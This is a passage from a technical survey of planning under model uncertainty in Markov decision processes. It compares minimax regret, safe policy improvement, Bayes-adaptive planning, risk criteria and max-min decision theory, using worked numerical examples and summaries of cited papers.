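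However, a low regret does not guarantee a high return. If the risky action earned −1,000 in the first model and 2,000 in the second, its largest regret would be 1,005, compared with 1,995 for the safe action. Minimax regret would still favour the risky action, but a planner who cannot survive a loss of 1,000 should not take it.

A common objection is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose a reckless action becomes available that earns 100 in the first model and loses 100,000 in the second. The regrets become:

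| Action | Regret in model 1 | Regret in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95 | 95 |
| Risky | 95.1 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0 | 100,100 |

Adding the reckless action makes the planner prefer the safe action to the risky one, even if randomising is allowed. Yet the planner never uses the reckless action, and the other two earn what they did before. Max-min does not have this problem, because a policy's worst-case return does not depend on what else is available. The problem matters in practice because the planner decides which actions to include in the model.

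### Why minimax regret is hard to compute

If only the rewards are uncertain, as in the problems Xu and Mannor studied in 2009, a policy's state visit frequencies are the same in every model. Its return is linear in these frequencies, so a linear program can find the minimax-regret policy when there are finitely many reward functions. The problem is harder when the transitions are uncertain.

For a single known model, regret does break down into steps. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give a Bellman equation for it. For an agent that minimises the cost of reaching a goal, the regret of a policy from state s is

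reg(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [gap(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · reg(s′)],

where gap(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a once and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally from the start. Adding up the gaps along the way gives the policy's total regret. The trouble is that each gap depends on the best possible costs later on, and therefore on nature's choices in later states.

For example, a courier can deliver a parcel by bicycle, which costs 1 or 8, or go to the station for free. From there, the bus costs 5 and the tram costs 0 or 10. The two unknown costs are independent, and the courier learns them only after choosing. The bus has a regret of at most 5, which occurs when the tram is free. The bicycle's regret can reach 8 and the tram's 9, so the bus has the smallest maximum regret of the three plans.

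Now suppose the planner lets nature choose a new model at each step. For the decision to go to the station, nature sets the tram's cost at 10 and the bicycle's at 1, which gives a gap of 5 − 1 = 4. At the station, nature makes the tram free, which gives the bus a gap of 5. The total is 9, so the planner picks the bicycle, even though the tram cannot cost both 10 and 0.

Rigter and colleagues state that this step-by-step method is exact when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent. This claim is wrong, because the courier's problem meets that condition and the method is not exact there. The method computes an upper bound on the regret. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding the lowest achievable regret is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, so an efficient exact method is unlikely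 to exist.

Even checking the regret of a single policy is hard, partly because the worst model need not be at a corner of the uncertainty set. In one example, the difference between two policies' returns is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and largest at x ≈ 0.54, so a planner who checked only the extremes would conclude that the policies are equally good.

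Rigter and colleagues also offer a compromise for dependent uncertainties, in which nature must keep the same model for n steps at a time. A larger n gives nature less freedom, but the optimisation at each state grows rapidly. With n = 2, the courier correctly takes the bus. In tests on medical decisions, a rescue robot and an underwater glider whose 12 candidate models were hourly forecasts of ocean currents, increasing n lowered the regret, and the method generally did much better than standard robust planning. It also beat an older approximation that compares each action only with the one that has the lowest immediate cost, and so overlooks actions that cost more now but reduce later costs. An exact search over stationary deterministic policies was competitive but too slow for the medical problem.

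### Preparing several policies

When the model is unknown but fixed, Engelen and colleagues propose computing a small portfolio of policies in advance and letting the agent find out which works best. In one example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1 and succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)² when calibrated to c. With the single setting c = 1/2, regret can be as high as 1/4. With the three settings 0, 1/2 and 1, the best one has a regret of at most 1/16, and with five evenly spaced settings, at most 1/64.

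To build a portfolio for larger problems, their method divides the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells and computes the best policy for the middle of each. It then groups policies with similar regrets and keeps one from each group. In a data-centre cooling problem with returns of up to 2,080, the largest regret over 1,000 sampled models fell from 14.3 with one policy to 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. The true largest regrets may be higher, since the sample could miss the worst model. The improvement was small relative to the returns, because even the single policy lost less than 1 percent of the maximum return.

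These figures assume that the agent always uses the best policy in the portfolio, but in practice it must find that policy by trial. With ten policies, only about half the test runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials. The other runs recommended policies that were almost as good.

### Regret in training agents

Minimax regret can also help when a designer trains an agent in simulated environments. An agent may learn a proxy goal that produces the intended behaviour during training but not afterwards, which is called goal misgeneralisation. For example, if the cheese in a maze is almost always in the top-left corner during training, a simulated mouse may learn to go to that corner instead of to the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training on regret prevents this.

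They proved two results about agents that see the whole maze, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. First, if at most a fraction ε of the training mazes distinguish the two goals, a policy can pursue the proxy goal everywhere and still come within ε of the best average return. Second, minimax regret rules this out, because a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret must be within ε of optimal in every maze, however rare. This holds because the agent can tell the mazes apart, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero.

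A single unsolvable maze, like the rigged deck in the card game, makes every policy's worst-case return zero, so max-min return can't distinguish between policies. The maze adds nothing to any policy's regret, because even the best policy fails there.

The experiments used three grid worlds. In two, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner or on a dish, and in the third it collected keys to open chests. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training levels from a fixed distribution. The regret-based methods also save levels in which the agent seems to have high regret, and train on those. One of these methods, ACCEL, edits the saved levels to create similar ones.

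Domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10 percent of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the corner world, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1 percent of levels distinguished the two. When given the exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero percentage tested, down to 0.001 percent.

The exact regret is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the best possible return in each level. The practical version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level so far. This failed in the key world, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The levels that distinguish the two goals had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance and its regret appeared low. The methods also assume that the reward is correct in these rare levels, where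 a designer is most likely to have overlooked a mistake.

### Improving on a policy already in use

A hospital or company often has a policy that works and wants to replace it only with something better. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare each candidate with this baseline policy π_B in the same model:

max over π of [ min over P in U of (R(π, P) − R(π_B, P)) ].

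The result is never negative, because the planner can always keep the baseline. If U contains the true model, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

The usual test is stricter because it requires the new policy's worst-case return to exceed the baseline's best-case return. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, a new policy earns 11 in one model and −9 in another, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The new policy is better by 1 in both models, but the usual test rejects it because −9 is less than 10. The baseline would also fail the test against itself. The uncertainty affects both policies equally, so it should not count against the new one.

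As in planning against a list of models, the best guarantee may require randomising, here between changes that each help in only one model.

Comparing with a fixed baseline also avoids the objection about unused options, because a policy's score depends only on its own returns and the baseline's. Adding the reckless action could not change how the safe and risky actions rank.

Finding the best improvement is NP-hard even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, so Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that treats the transition probabilities of the baseline's actions as known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. The new policy follows the baseline where the data are poor and departs from it where an improvement is clear. The assumption is reasonable when most of the data come from running the baseline. But if the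 estimates for the baseline's actions are too pessimistic, the new policy can be worse than the baseline, so the approximation loses the strict guarantee.

Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on a model of website customers and on a battery that buys and sells electricity. With little data, planning on the estimated website model could do much worse than the baseline, while the approximation reliably did better than the baseline. For the battery, they treated the physics of charging as known and only the movements between ten price levels as uncertain. This greatly reduced the data needed, and the approximation gave the best results in most cases.

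## Planning with a prior over models

An uncertainty set separates plausible models from implausible ones but does not rank the plausible ones. A prior gives each model a probability. The agent can then maximise its average return over the models and work out in advance how these probabilities will change as it acts.

### The Bayes-adaptive MDP

Suppose an action leads to state G with an unknown probability p and to state B otherwise. A common prior for p is the Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters act as counts of imaginary observations. With α imaginary visits to G and β to B, the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and the mean of p is α/(α + β). One imaginary visit to each state gives a uniform prior with mean 1/2.

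The agent now takes the action four times and reaches G three times and B once. The likelihood of this record is proportional to p³(1 − p). Multiplying it by the uniform prior gives a Dirichlet distribution with counts 4 and 2, so the new mean of p is 4/6, whereas the observed frequency is 3/4. To update the distribution, the agent only needs to add one to the matching count for each observation. An action with more than two possible next states has more counts.

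The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes these counts part of the state. The idea goes back to work by Martin in 1967 and Duff in 2002. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, describe the construction as follows:

1. The enlarged state is a pair (s, b) of the visible state s and the current posterior b over the transition probabilities.
2. After action a, the agent reaches s′ with probability P̄(s′), which is the average of P(s, a, s′) over b.
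3. Bayes' rule turns b into a new posterior b′, and the agent continues from (s′, b′).

The Bellman equation for this larger MDP is

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P̄(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b′)].

An average replaces nature's minimum, and the value now depends on the posterior. The agent knows the transition probabilities of the enlarged MDP, but not those of the original. With counts 4 and 2, for instance, it reaches G with probability 4/6, and the counts then become 5 and 2. The probability of reaching G twice in a row is 4/6 · 5/7, or about 0.48. Fixing p at 4/6 would give 0.44, because it ignores the fact that one visit to G makes another more likely.

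A policy for this MDP can choose an action for what it reveals. Suppose a robot has two deliveries to make and earns 1 for each success. Its usual route succeeds with probability 0.55. A new route has an unknown success probability with a uniform prior. Taking the usual route twice earns 1.10 on average. If the robot tries the new route first, it expects 0.5 from that delivery. After a success, the new route's mean rises to 2/3 and the robot uses it again. After a failure, the mean falls to 1/3 and the robot returns to the usual route. The total is

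0.5 + ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

Trying the new route loses 0.05 on the first delivery and gains about 0.058 on the second. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a Bayes-adaptive policy explores when the expected benefit of resolving uncertainty exceeds the action's expected loss. With more deliveries ahead, the robot could accept a larger loss on the first one. A max-min planner whose uncertainty set contains every success probability from 0 to 1 would never try the new route.

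As Guez and colleagues note, the Bayes-adaptive policy cannot do better on average than an agent that knows the true model. A robot that knew the new route's success probability would expect about 1.30. Exploration does not help in every problem. The owner of the machine with a breakdown risk of 1 or 2 percent learns something every month, but each month without a breakdown strengthens the case for keeping the machine, so the information never changes the decision.

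*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learning a posterior from logged data and using it as the prior for Bayes-optimal planning.

### When the state is hidden as well

An agent in a POMDP cannot count transitions, because it does not see them. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP therefore includes the counts in the hidden state, and the agent's belief is a probability distribution over pairs of an original state and a possible set of counts.

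Take the sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, and give the machine's fault probability q a uniform prior, with one imaginary fault and one imaginary fault-free machine. Suppose the alarm sounds. There are two explanations:

- The machine is faulty, and the counts are now 2 and 1. This has probability 0.8.
- The machine works, and the counts are now 1 and 2. This has probability 0.2.

The predicted fault probability for the next machine is 0.8 · 2/3 + 0.2 · 1/3 = 0.6. If the agent had seen the fault directly, the prediction would be 2/3. The agent therefore learns less about q from unreliable evidence than it would from seeing the state. After n machines, it must keep track of n + 1 possible pairs of counts. When hidden states follow one another over time, the number of possible counts grows much faster, because many hidden paths can explain the same observations.

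If the sensor's accuracy is also unknown, the hidden state includes counts for the observations too. The agent may then be unable to identify the model, however much data it collects. For example, a fault probability of 0.7 with an accuracy of 0.8 produces an alarm 62 percent of the time, and so does a fault probability of 0.3 with an accuracy of 0.2. An agent that observes only alarms can never tell these two models apart, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior.

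### Why planners sample

The enlarged state space is far too big for exact planning. With two actions and five possible next states, each step can continue in ten ways, so there are ten billion possible histories after ten steps. Storing counts instead of full histories merges some histories, but the number still grows quickly. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in terms of integrals: the planner must average over all the models again after every possible new observation.

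Posterior sampling is a substitute that takes little computation. The agent draws one model from the posterior, follows the best policy for it, and draws again later. In the delivery example, the sampled success probability of the new route exceeds 0.55 in 45 percent of cases, so the robot would try that route 45 percent of the time. It would do so even on its last delivery, when the information can't improve any later decision.

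Guez and colleagues instead approximate the Bayes-optimal policy itself. Their method, Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), builds a search tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

1. Draw one model from the current posterior.
2. Simulate an episode in that model. At each point in the tree, prefer actions with high average returns so far, plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
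3. On leaving the known part of the tree, add a new node and finish the episode with a simple default policy.
4. Update the average return of every action taken on the way.

The planner never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. It does not need to, because the models in the simulations that reach a branch are already samples from the posterior for that branch. For example, if the planner draws the new route's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulates one delivery, success is more likely when the drawn probability is high. The average probability among the simulations that reach the "success" branch is therefore 2/3, which is the posterior mean. BAMCP also saves computation by drawing only the transition probabilities that an episode uses.

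Guez and colleagues prove that the values at the root converge to nearly Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. In tests with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP earned a reward of 965 in a maze, compared with 671 for the best other method under the same time limit. On a 10 × 10 grid, it earned 32.7, compared with 21.8 for the best other method. But on a simple problem with two loops, it earned 387.6, hardly more than the 386.0 earned by a method that just adds a reward for visiting unfamiliar states.

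BAMCP works only with discrete states and actions. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends it to continuous ones. The planner represents the posterior by K neural-network models trained on the same data, with equal initial weights. After each transition, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as in planning against a finite list of models.

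In a continuous space, almost every simulation would reach a new state, and the tree would never grow deep. Chen and colleagues therefore limit the number of next states at each node and revisit old ones. With this change, reaching a branch is no longer evidence for the model that the planner drew. BAMCP's method of sorting the models no longer works, so their planner has to update the models' weights explicitly at every step.

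All K models can also be wrong in the same region, in which case no reweighting helps. Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models' predictions of future value disagree. They report significantly better results than leading methods on twelve simulated robot tasks and three fusion reactor control tasks. Because of the penalty, the planner converges to the best policy for a deliberately pessimistic problem, so these results are not evidence for averaging alone.

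*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty and trains a recurrent neural network on simulated episodes, each of which takes place in one of 100 learned models. The model stays the same throughout an episode, so the network can learn to recognise from its history which model it is in. Most of the computation happens during training, and the trained agent does not need to search a tree.

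The quality of the approximate posterior matters. When Ni and colleagues used 5 models instead of 100, the average score on twelve locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 65.9. The length of the simulated episodes mattered even more. Stopping simulations earlier, at a much lower level of model uncertainty, cut the score from 80.1 to 22.5. A short simulation ends with an estimate of all later rewards, which can be far too optimistic for actions that the data do not cover, whereas a long simulation replaces most of that estimate with simulated rewards.

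Removing the network's memory tests whether the agent benefits from adapting. Without memory, the score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on the same locomotion datasets and from 43.2 to 1.3 on four maze datasets. It rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8, on nine other locomotion datasets. The Bayes-adaptive formulation therefore helped greatly on the mazes but little or not at all on the locomotion tasks.

de Vries and colleagues combine both approaches. A network learns to summarise the posterior, and a planner uses it to simulate a group of possible futures, repeatedly discarding the less promising ones. More planning clearly helped in a small gridworld but slightly hurt in a function-optimisation task. The only rival they tested failed to learn at all in their set-up, so the experiments do not show how much the method improves on earlier ones.

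Planners that represent beliefs by samples can also run out of distinct samples, because resampling copies likely samples and drops unlikely ones until, after many steps, only a few distinct ones remain. A fixed unknown model makes this worse, because nothing in the dynamics spreads the samples out again. In *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress the belief into a vector, from which the planner can draw fresh samples at every step. On a 20 × 20 RockSample grid with 20 rocks, their planner outperformed all four planners it was compared with by a large margin. However, Solinas and colleagues assumed known transition probabilities and did not test the method on problems where these must be learned.

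### Averaging over models without learning

A multi-model MDP has a list of models with weights wᵢ, and the planner maximises the weighted average return Σ wᵢVᵢ(π). A robust planner would instead let nature choose the weights, which leads to the least favourable prior. If the policy may use the whole history, the multi-model problem is a Bayes-adaptive problem with prior w. But in many applications, planners want a rule that depends only on the current state and time, such as a treatment guideline that every doctor can follow. Such a rule cannot be adapted to what the agent learns about the model. In the delivery example, the best rule of this kind earns 1.10 instead of 1.108.

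Maximizing the average value over fixed models is NP-hard even with only two models of equal weight. Benyamine and colleagues credit this result to Le Tallec (2007) and use a small example to show why ordinary dynamic programming fails. A machine earns 1 each month and survives the month with an unknown probability X, which is uniform between 0 and 1. The discount factor is ½. If X is redrawn every month, the machine's value solves v = 1 + ½ · ½ · v, which gives 4/3, or about 1.33. If X is fixed, the average value is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

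The fixed case is worth more because a machine that has survived is probably reliable. Under the Dirichlet counts, the predicted chance that a working machine survives is 1/2 in the first month, 2/3 in the second and 3/4 in the third, so the chance of surviving t months is 1/(t + 1). The expected discounted rewards add up to 1 + ½ · ½ + ¼ · ⅓ + … = 2 ln 2. A Bellman equation must therefore include the counts as well as the machine's condition to find the right value.

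### Criteria between the average and the worst case

A prior also allows criteria that are more cautious than the average but less cautious than the worst case. Suppose the machine's breakdown risk is 1 percent with probability 0.80, 2 percent with probability 0.15 and 5 percent with probability 0.05. Running it until it breaks is then worth 50.3, 33.6 or 16.8. The table shows the value of this policy under different criteria and the resulting decision if a buyer offered 30.

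| Criterion | Value of running the machine | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over models | 46.1 | Keep |
| 10th percentile | 33.6 | Keep |
| Average of the worst 10 percent | 25.2 | Sell |
| Worst case | 16.8 | Sell |

Percentile optimisation, which Delage and Mannor studied in 2010, fixes a probability, here 90 percent, and looks for the policy that maximises the return level reached with at least that probability. The probability is taken over the models, and the return in each model is an expected return. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general.

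A percentile doesn't measure how bad the cases below it are. If the 5 percent risk in the example were 100 percent, the 10th percentile would still be 33.6, but the average of the worst cases, called the conditional value at risk, would fall from 25.2 to 17.3. In 2020, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik proposed mixing this tail average with the ordinary average. With equal weights, running the machine scores 35.6 in the original example, and the owner keeps it.

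These criteria need a known distribution over models. The method Schnitzer and colleagues developed for the drone in changing weather gives a percentile-type guarantee using only environments sampled from the unknown distribution. But it certifies a policy that another method has produced and does not search for the policy with the best percentile.

### Uncertainty sets from a posterior

A robust planner can also take its uncertainty set from a posterior over models. If the set U contains the true model with posterior probability 95 percent, then a policy's worst-case return over U is a lower bound on the 5th percentile of its return under the posterior, by the same coverage argument as for sets built from data. If U is also rectangular, robust planning over it is therefore a tractable, cautious substitute for percentile optimisation.

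The table shows how much smaller such sets are than those built without a prior, using the example of a machine that broke down in 5 of 100 months. The breakdown risk is the only unknown. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with counts 6 and 96. All the sets are 95 percent sets, and the table also gives the return that each guarantees for running the machine.

| Set | Breakdown risk | Guaranteed return |
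|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding interval | 0 to 18.6 percent | 5.2 |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | 1.6 to 11.3 percent | 8.2 |
| Central posterior interval | 2.2 to 11.2 percent | 8.3 |
| Single posterior quantile | 10.1 percent | 9.1 |

The posterior interval is much tighter than the distribution-free Hoeffding interval but barely tighter than the Clopper–Pearson interval, which also uses the binomial distribution of the counts. So most of the gain in this example comes from the binomial model rather than the prior. An informative prior would contribute more. If experience with similar machines justified a prior equivalent to observing 5 breakdowns in 100 months, the 95 percent quantile would fall to 7.8 percent and the guaranteed return would rise to 11.5.

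The guarantee in the last row of the table is valid even though its single-point set almost certainly does not contain the true risk, because the return falls as the risk rises and the true risk is below 10.1 percent with posterior probability 95 percent. A set only has to contain some model that is at least as bad for the policy as the true one. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russel, 2019) builds on this idea and uses Bayesian inference to choose the size and position of the sets.

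In a larger problem, the planner does not know in advance which errors are harmful, because that depends on the values of the next states, which depend on the policy and the set. The set must therefore account for several possible value functions, so it is larger than a single point.

### Which criteria allow dynamic programming

Percentiles and tail averages are hard to optimise, and Benyamine and colleagues proved that hardly any moderately cautious alternatives have a Bellman equation. They treat the transition probabilities as random, so each policy's expected return is also random, and a criterion assigns a score to its distribution. Dynamic programming works if scoring one step at a time, with the later scores taken as given, produces the same result as scoring the whole return.

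The theorem requires this to hold for all finite discounted MDPs in which the probabilities at different states are independent and the plausible models form a convex set. It also makes three assumptions about the criterion:

- The score depends only on the distribution of the return, not on which model produces which return.
- Raising the return in some models without lowering it in any other never lowers the score.
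- The score is not the same for every distribution.

If the model is fixed, the only criteria left are the worst case and the best case. If the model is redrawn independently every period, the average is left too. Benyamine and colleagues also replaced the second assumption with a continuity condition, under which small changes in the distribution's quantiles change the score only slightly. This condition excludes the worst and best cases, because a model with a tiny probability can determine either of them. Only the average then remains if the model is redrawn every period, and no criterion remains if it is fixed.

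The proof narrows down the possible criteria in steps:

1. A small MDP shows that doubling all returns must double the score, and that the score of a sum of two independent returns must equal the sum of their scores.
2. By a known theorem from statistics, any criterion with the second property that also satisfies the assumptions is a mixture of scores of the form (1/β) ln E[exp(βX)], where X is the return. This formula approaches the worst case as β goes to minus infinity, the average as β goes to zero and the best case as β goes to infinity.
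3. Doubling the returns has the same effect as doubling β and then doubling the score. Since the score must simply double, only the three limits can be part of the mixture.
4. The score of a product of two independent non-negative returns must equal the product of their scores. This rules out mixing the three.

The first step excludes percentiles and tail averages. Let X and Y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each has a 10th percentile of 0.10, but the 10th percentile of X + Y is 0.45 rather than 0.20, because X and Y are rarely both low. The average of the worst 10 percent is 0.05 for X and for Y, but 0.30 for X + Y. The fourth step excludes compromises such as the midpoint between the worst and best case. This midpoint is ½ for X, Y and XY, but the product of the midpoints of X and Y is ¼.

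The theorem concerns Bellman equations whose values depend only on the original state, so enlarging the state can avoid it. The Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the posterior to the state to optimise the average over models. For MDPs with known probabilities, where the risk comes from bad luck instead of a bad model, researchers have optimised tail averages by adding the rewards collected so far. Benyamine and colleagues suggest that similar additions might work for unknown models. The choice of addition matters, however. With known probabilities, adding the current risk level gives correct results for percentiles but can fail to find the best policy for tail averages.

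Another option is to drop the first assumption and apply a criterion such as the tail average separately at each step. This nested criterion has a Bellman equation by construction, but its score can depend on the order of rewards, and the resulting policy's overall level of risk is hard to determine. Planners can also improve the original score directly by gradient ascent, which needs no Bellman equation, but the best policy may depend on the whole history, which makes it harder to represent.

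## Max-min and Bayesian planning compared

A Bayesian agent in the three-state example starts with a probability for each of the two possible values of p, 0 and 1. The table shows how its expected return, with a discount factor of 0.9, depends on the probability it gives to the true value.

| Prior probability of the true value | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4.29 |
| 1/10 | 3.84 |
| 0 | 0 |
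| 1/2, but p switches after the first visit to s₀ | 0.45 |

With an even prior, the Bayesian agent has an even chance of reaching G on its first visit. The result reveals p, so the agent reaches G on every later visit. The Bayesian and max-min values are both 4.29, because the even prior is the least favourable one. The Bayesian agent may take a₁ first, which returns 4.74 if p = 1 and 3.84 if p = 0, while the max-min agent tosses a coin to choose its first action and has an expected return of 4.29 in both cases.

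An agent that gives the wrong value a probability of 0.9 goes to B once and then corrects itself. It loses 0.9 by doing so, and would lose no more with a prior of 0.999999 on the wrong value, because one visit reveals the true value. A bad prior does harm for longer when the evidence is noisy. If p were 0.2 or 0.8, each visit would change the odds by a factor of 4. An agent would then need about three visits on average to change its mind if it started at 9 to 1 against the truth, and about eight if it started at 999 to 1.

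A prior of zero on the truth, however, stays zero whatever the agent observes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. If the agent keeps its belief, it goes to B forever. A max-min agent whose uncertainty set contained only the wrong value would do the same.

In the last row, the agent infers p from its first visit and goes to B from then on. The max-min agent for a fixed p would fail in the same way, since it acts identically after the first visit. Both agents wrongly assume that p is fixed. The best stationary policy, which Grand-Clément computes for this example, tosses a coin on every visit. It returns 2.37 however often p switches, provided that p does not depend on the toss. If p switches only once, an agent that always infers p from its latest visit does better, with an expected return of 3.56.

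### The case for a set of models

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Daniel Ellsberg described these choices in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) and pointed out that no prior explains both. Someone who prefers red to black must think red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises both probabilities equally, so that person should also prefer "red or yellow".

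A max-min agent makes both of the popular choices. In the worst case, a bet on red wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on black with probability 0, while a bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 and a bet on "black or yellow" with probability 2/3.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler found axioms that lead to max-min choices in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). They kept most of the axioms behind Bayesian theory. For example, the agent can rank all options and never prefers an option that is worse in every state of the world. They weakened the axiom of independence, which requires that an agent who prefers option f to option g also prefers a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h.

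The urn shows why a max-min agent violates independence. The agent prefers red to black, but it prefers a coin toss between black and yellow to one between red and yellow. The first toss wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, while the second may win with a probability of only 1/6, because yellow hedges a bet on black but not a bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is worth the same in every state and so cannot be a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much. They prove that an agent who satisfies their axioms ranks options by the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. This set is derived from the agent's choices, so the theorem does not specify which models a planner should include.

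Another argument for sets is that ignorance does not determine a prior. Suppose the owner of the machine knows only that the monthly breakdown risk is between 1 and 2 percent, so the average lifetime is between 50 and 100 months. Running the machine is worth 40.8 under a uniform prior over the risk and 42.7 under a uniform prior over the average lifetime. If a buyer offered 42, the owner would sell under the first prior and keep the machine under the second, though both seem to express the same ignorance. The worst-case value is 33.6 under either description. This argument does not apply when it is known how likely each value is, and Badings and colleagues accept Bayesian modelling in that case.

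Finally, the max-min guarantee holds for the true model if the set contains it, whereas a Bayes-optimal value is only an average over models.

### The case for a prior

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald proved that, under mild conditions, every undominated decision rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of Bayes-optimal rules. For a finite list of models, the proof is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its returns in the models. Because the agent can randomise, these points form a convex set, and an undominated policy lies on its upper edge. With two models, some line touches the set at that point and has every other policy on or below it. With more models, the line becomes a hyperplane. Its slope gives the weights of a prior for which the policy is optimal.

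An undominated max-min policy is therefore also a Bayesian policy, so a critic can ask why the planner does not state the prior and defend it. However, this prior changes with the decision. A max-min owner values the machine as if its breakdown risk were 2 percent, but would value a contract that pays out on a breakdown as if the risk were 1 percent. A Bayesian who thinks the three colours in Ellsberg's urn are equally likely could make both popular choices, but only by being indifferent between the options each time. Bayesians see this inconsistency as a reason to reject max-min, while its defenders reply that the agent has no single probability to be consistent with.

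Bayesians also object that the choice of set is as arbitrary as the choice of prior. Suppose a machine has run for 100 months without a breakdown and a buyer offers 20. The data give no reason to prefer a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for the monthly breakdown risk to a 99 percent one, but the choice changes the max-min owner's decision. The 95 percent interval reaches 3.6 percent, so running the machine is worth at least 21.8 and the owner keeps it. The 99 percent interval reaches 5.2 percent, which lowers the worst-case value to 16.4, so the owner sells.

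The objection is fair, but a confidence level specifies how often the procedure misses the true model, and others can check that. The owner still has to decide how often is too often, which depends on the consequences of a miss. A Bayesian calculation takes those consequences into account automatically.

### Abandoning a plan and refusing information

After any observation to which its prior gives a positive probability, a Bayesian agent finds that the rest of its original plan is still optimal. A max-min agent that updates every model separately may not. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Vanessa Kosoy wrote with Alexander Appel, who publishes as "Diffractor", contains a simple example. In Kosoy and Appel's introduction (2020), a fair coin lands and the agent, who can see it, says "heads" or "tails". The agent does not know which of two reward rules applies:

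- Under COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- Under REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

After tails, saying "tails" is at least as good as any alternative under both rules. The table shows the expected reward, before the coin lands, of different plans for what to say after heads.

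| Probability of saying "heads" after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best plan is to say "heads" with probability 1/4. Suppose the coin then lands heads. This is equally likely under both rules, so the agent learns nothing about which one applies. But if it considers only the reward still to come, saying "heads" with probability x earns x under COPY and 1 − x under REVERSE HEADS, so the agent now prefers x = 1/2 and abandons its plan. If it always does this, its guarantee before the coin lands falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

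The same kind of updating can make information harmful. Suppose an agent can take 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet has an expected value of 0.5, so the agent prefers it. Before the agent chooses, a friend offers to reveal whether the fair coin landed on the same side as a second, independent coin, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. If the coins match, the probability that the fair coin shows heads equals the second coin's unknown probability of heads, and if they don't, it equals that coin's unknown probability of tails. In both cases the bet's worst-case value is 0, so the agent switches to the certain 0.4. An agent that foresees this would refuse the information, and would even pay up to 0.1 to avoid it. The planner made a related mistake when it inspected a machine after every sensor reading, although trusting the sensor guaranteed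 more.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoided these problems in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. This means the set must contain every combination of one member's probabilities for the next observation with other members' probabilities for what follows each observation. The worst case after heads then places no restriction on the worst case after tails, so updating each prior separately never gives the planner a reason to abandon the original plan. Robust MDPs rely on the same condition.

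But making a set rectangular may add models that the agent knows are false. In the example with two reward rules, nature could apply COPY after heads and REVERSE HEADS after tails, which lowers the guarantee to 0.5. In the example with the friend, the enlarged set includes a model in which the fair coin never lands heads.

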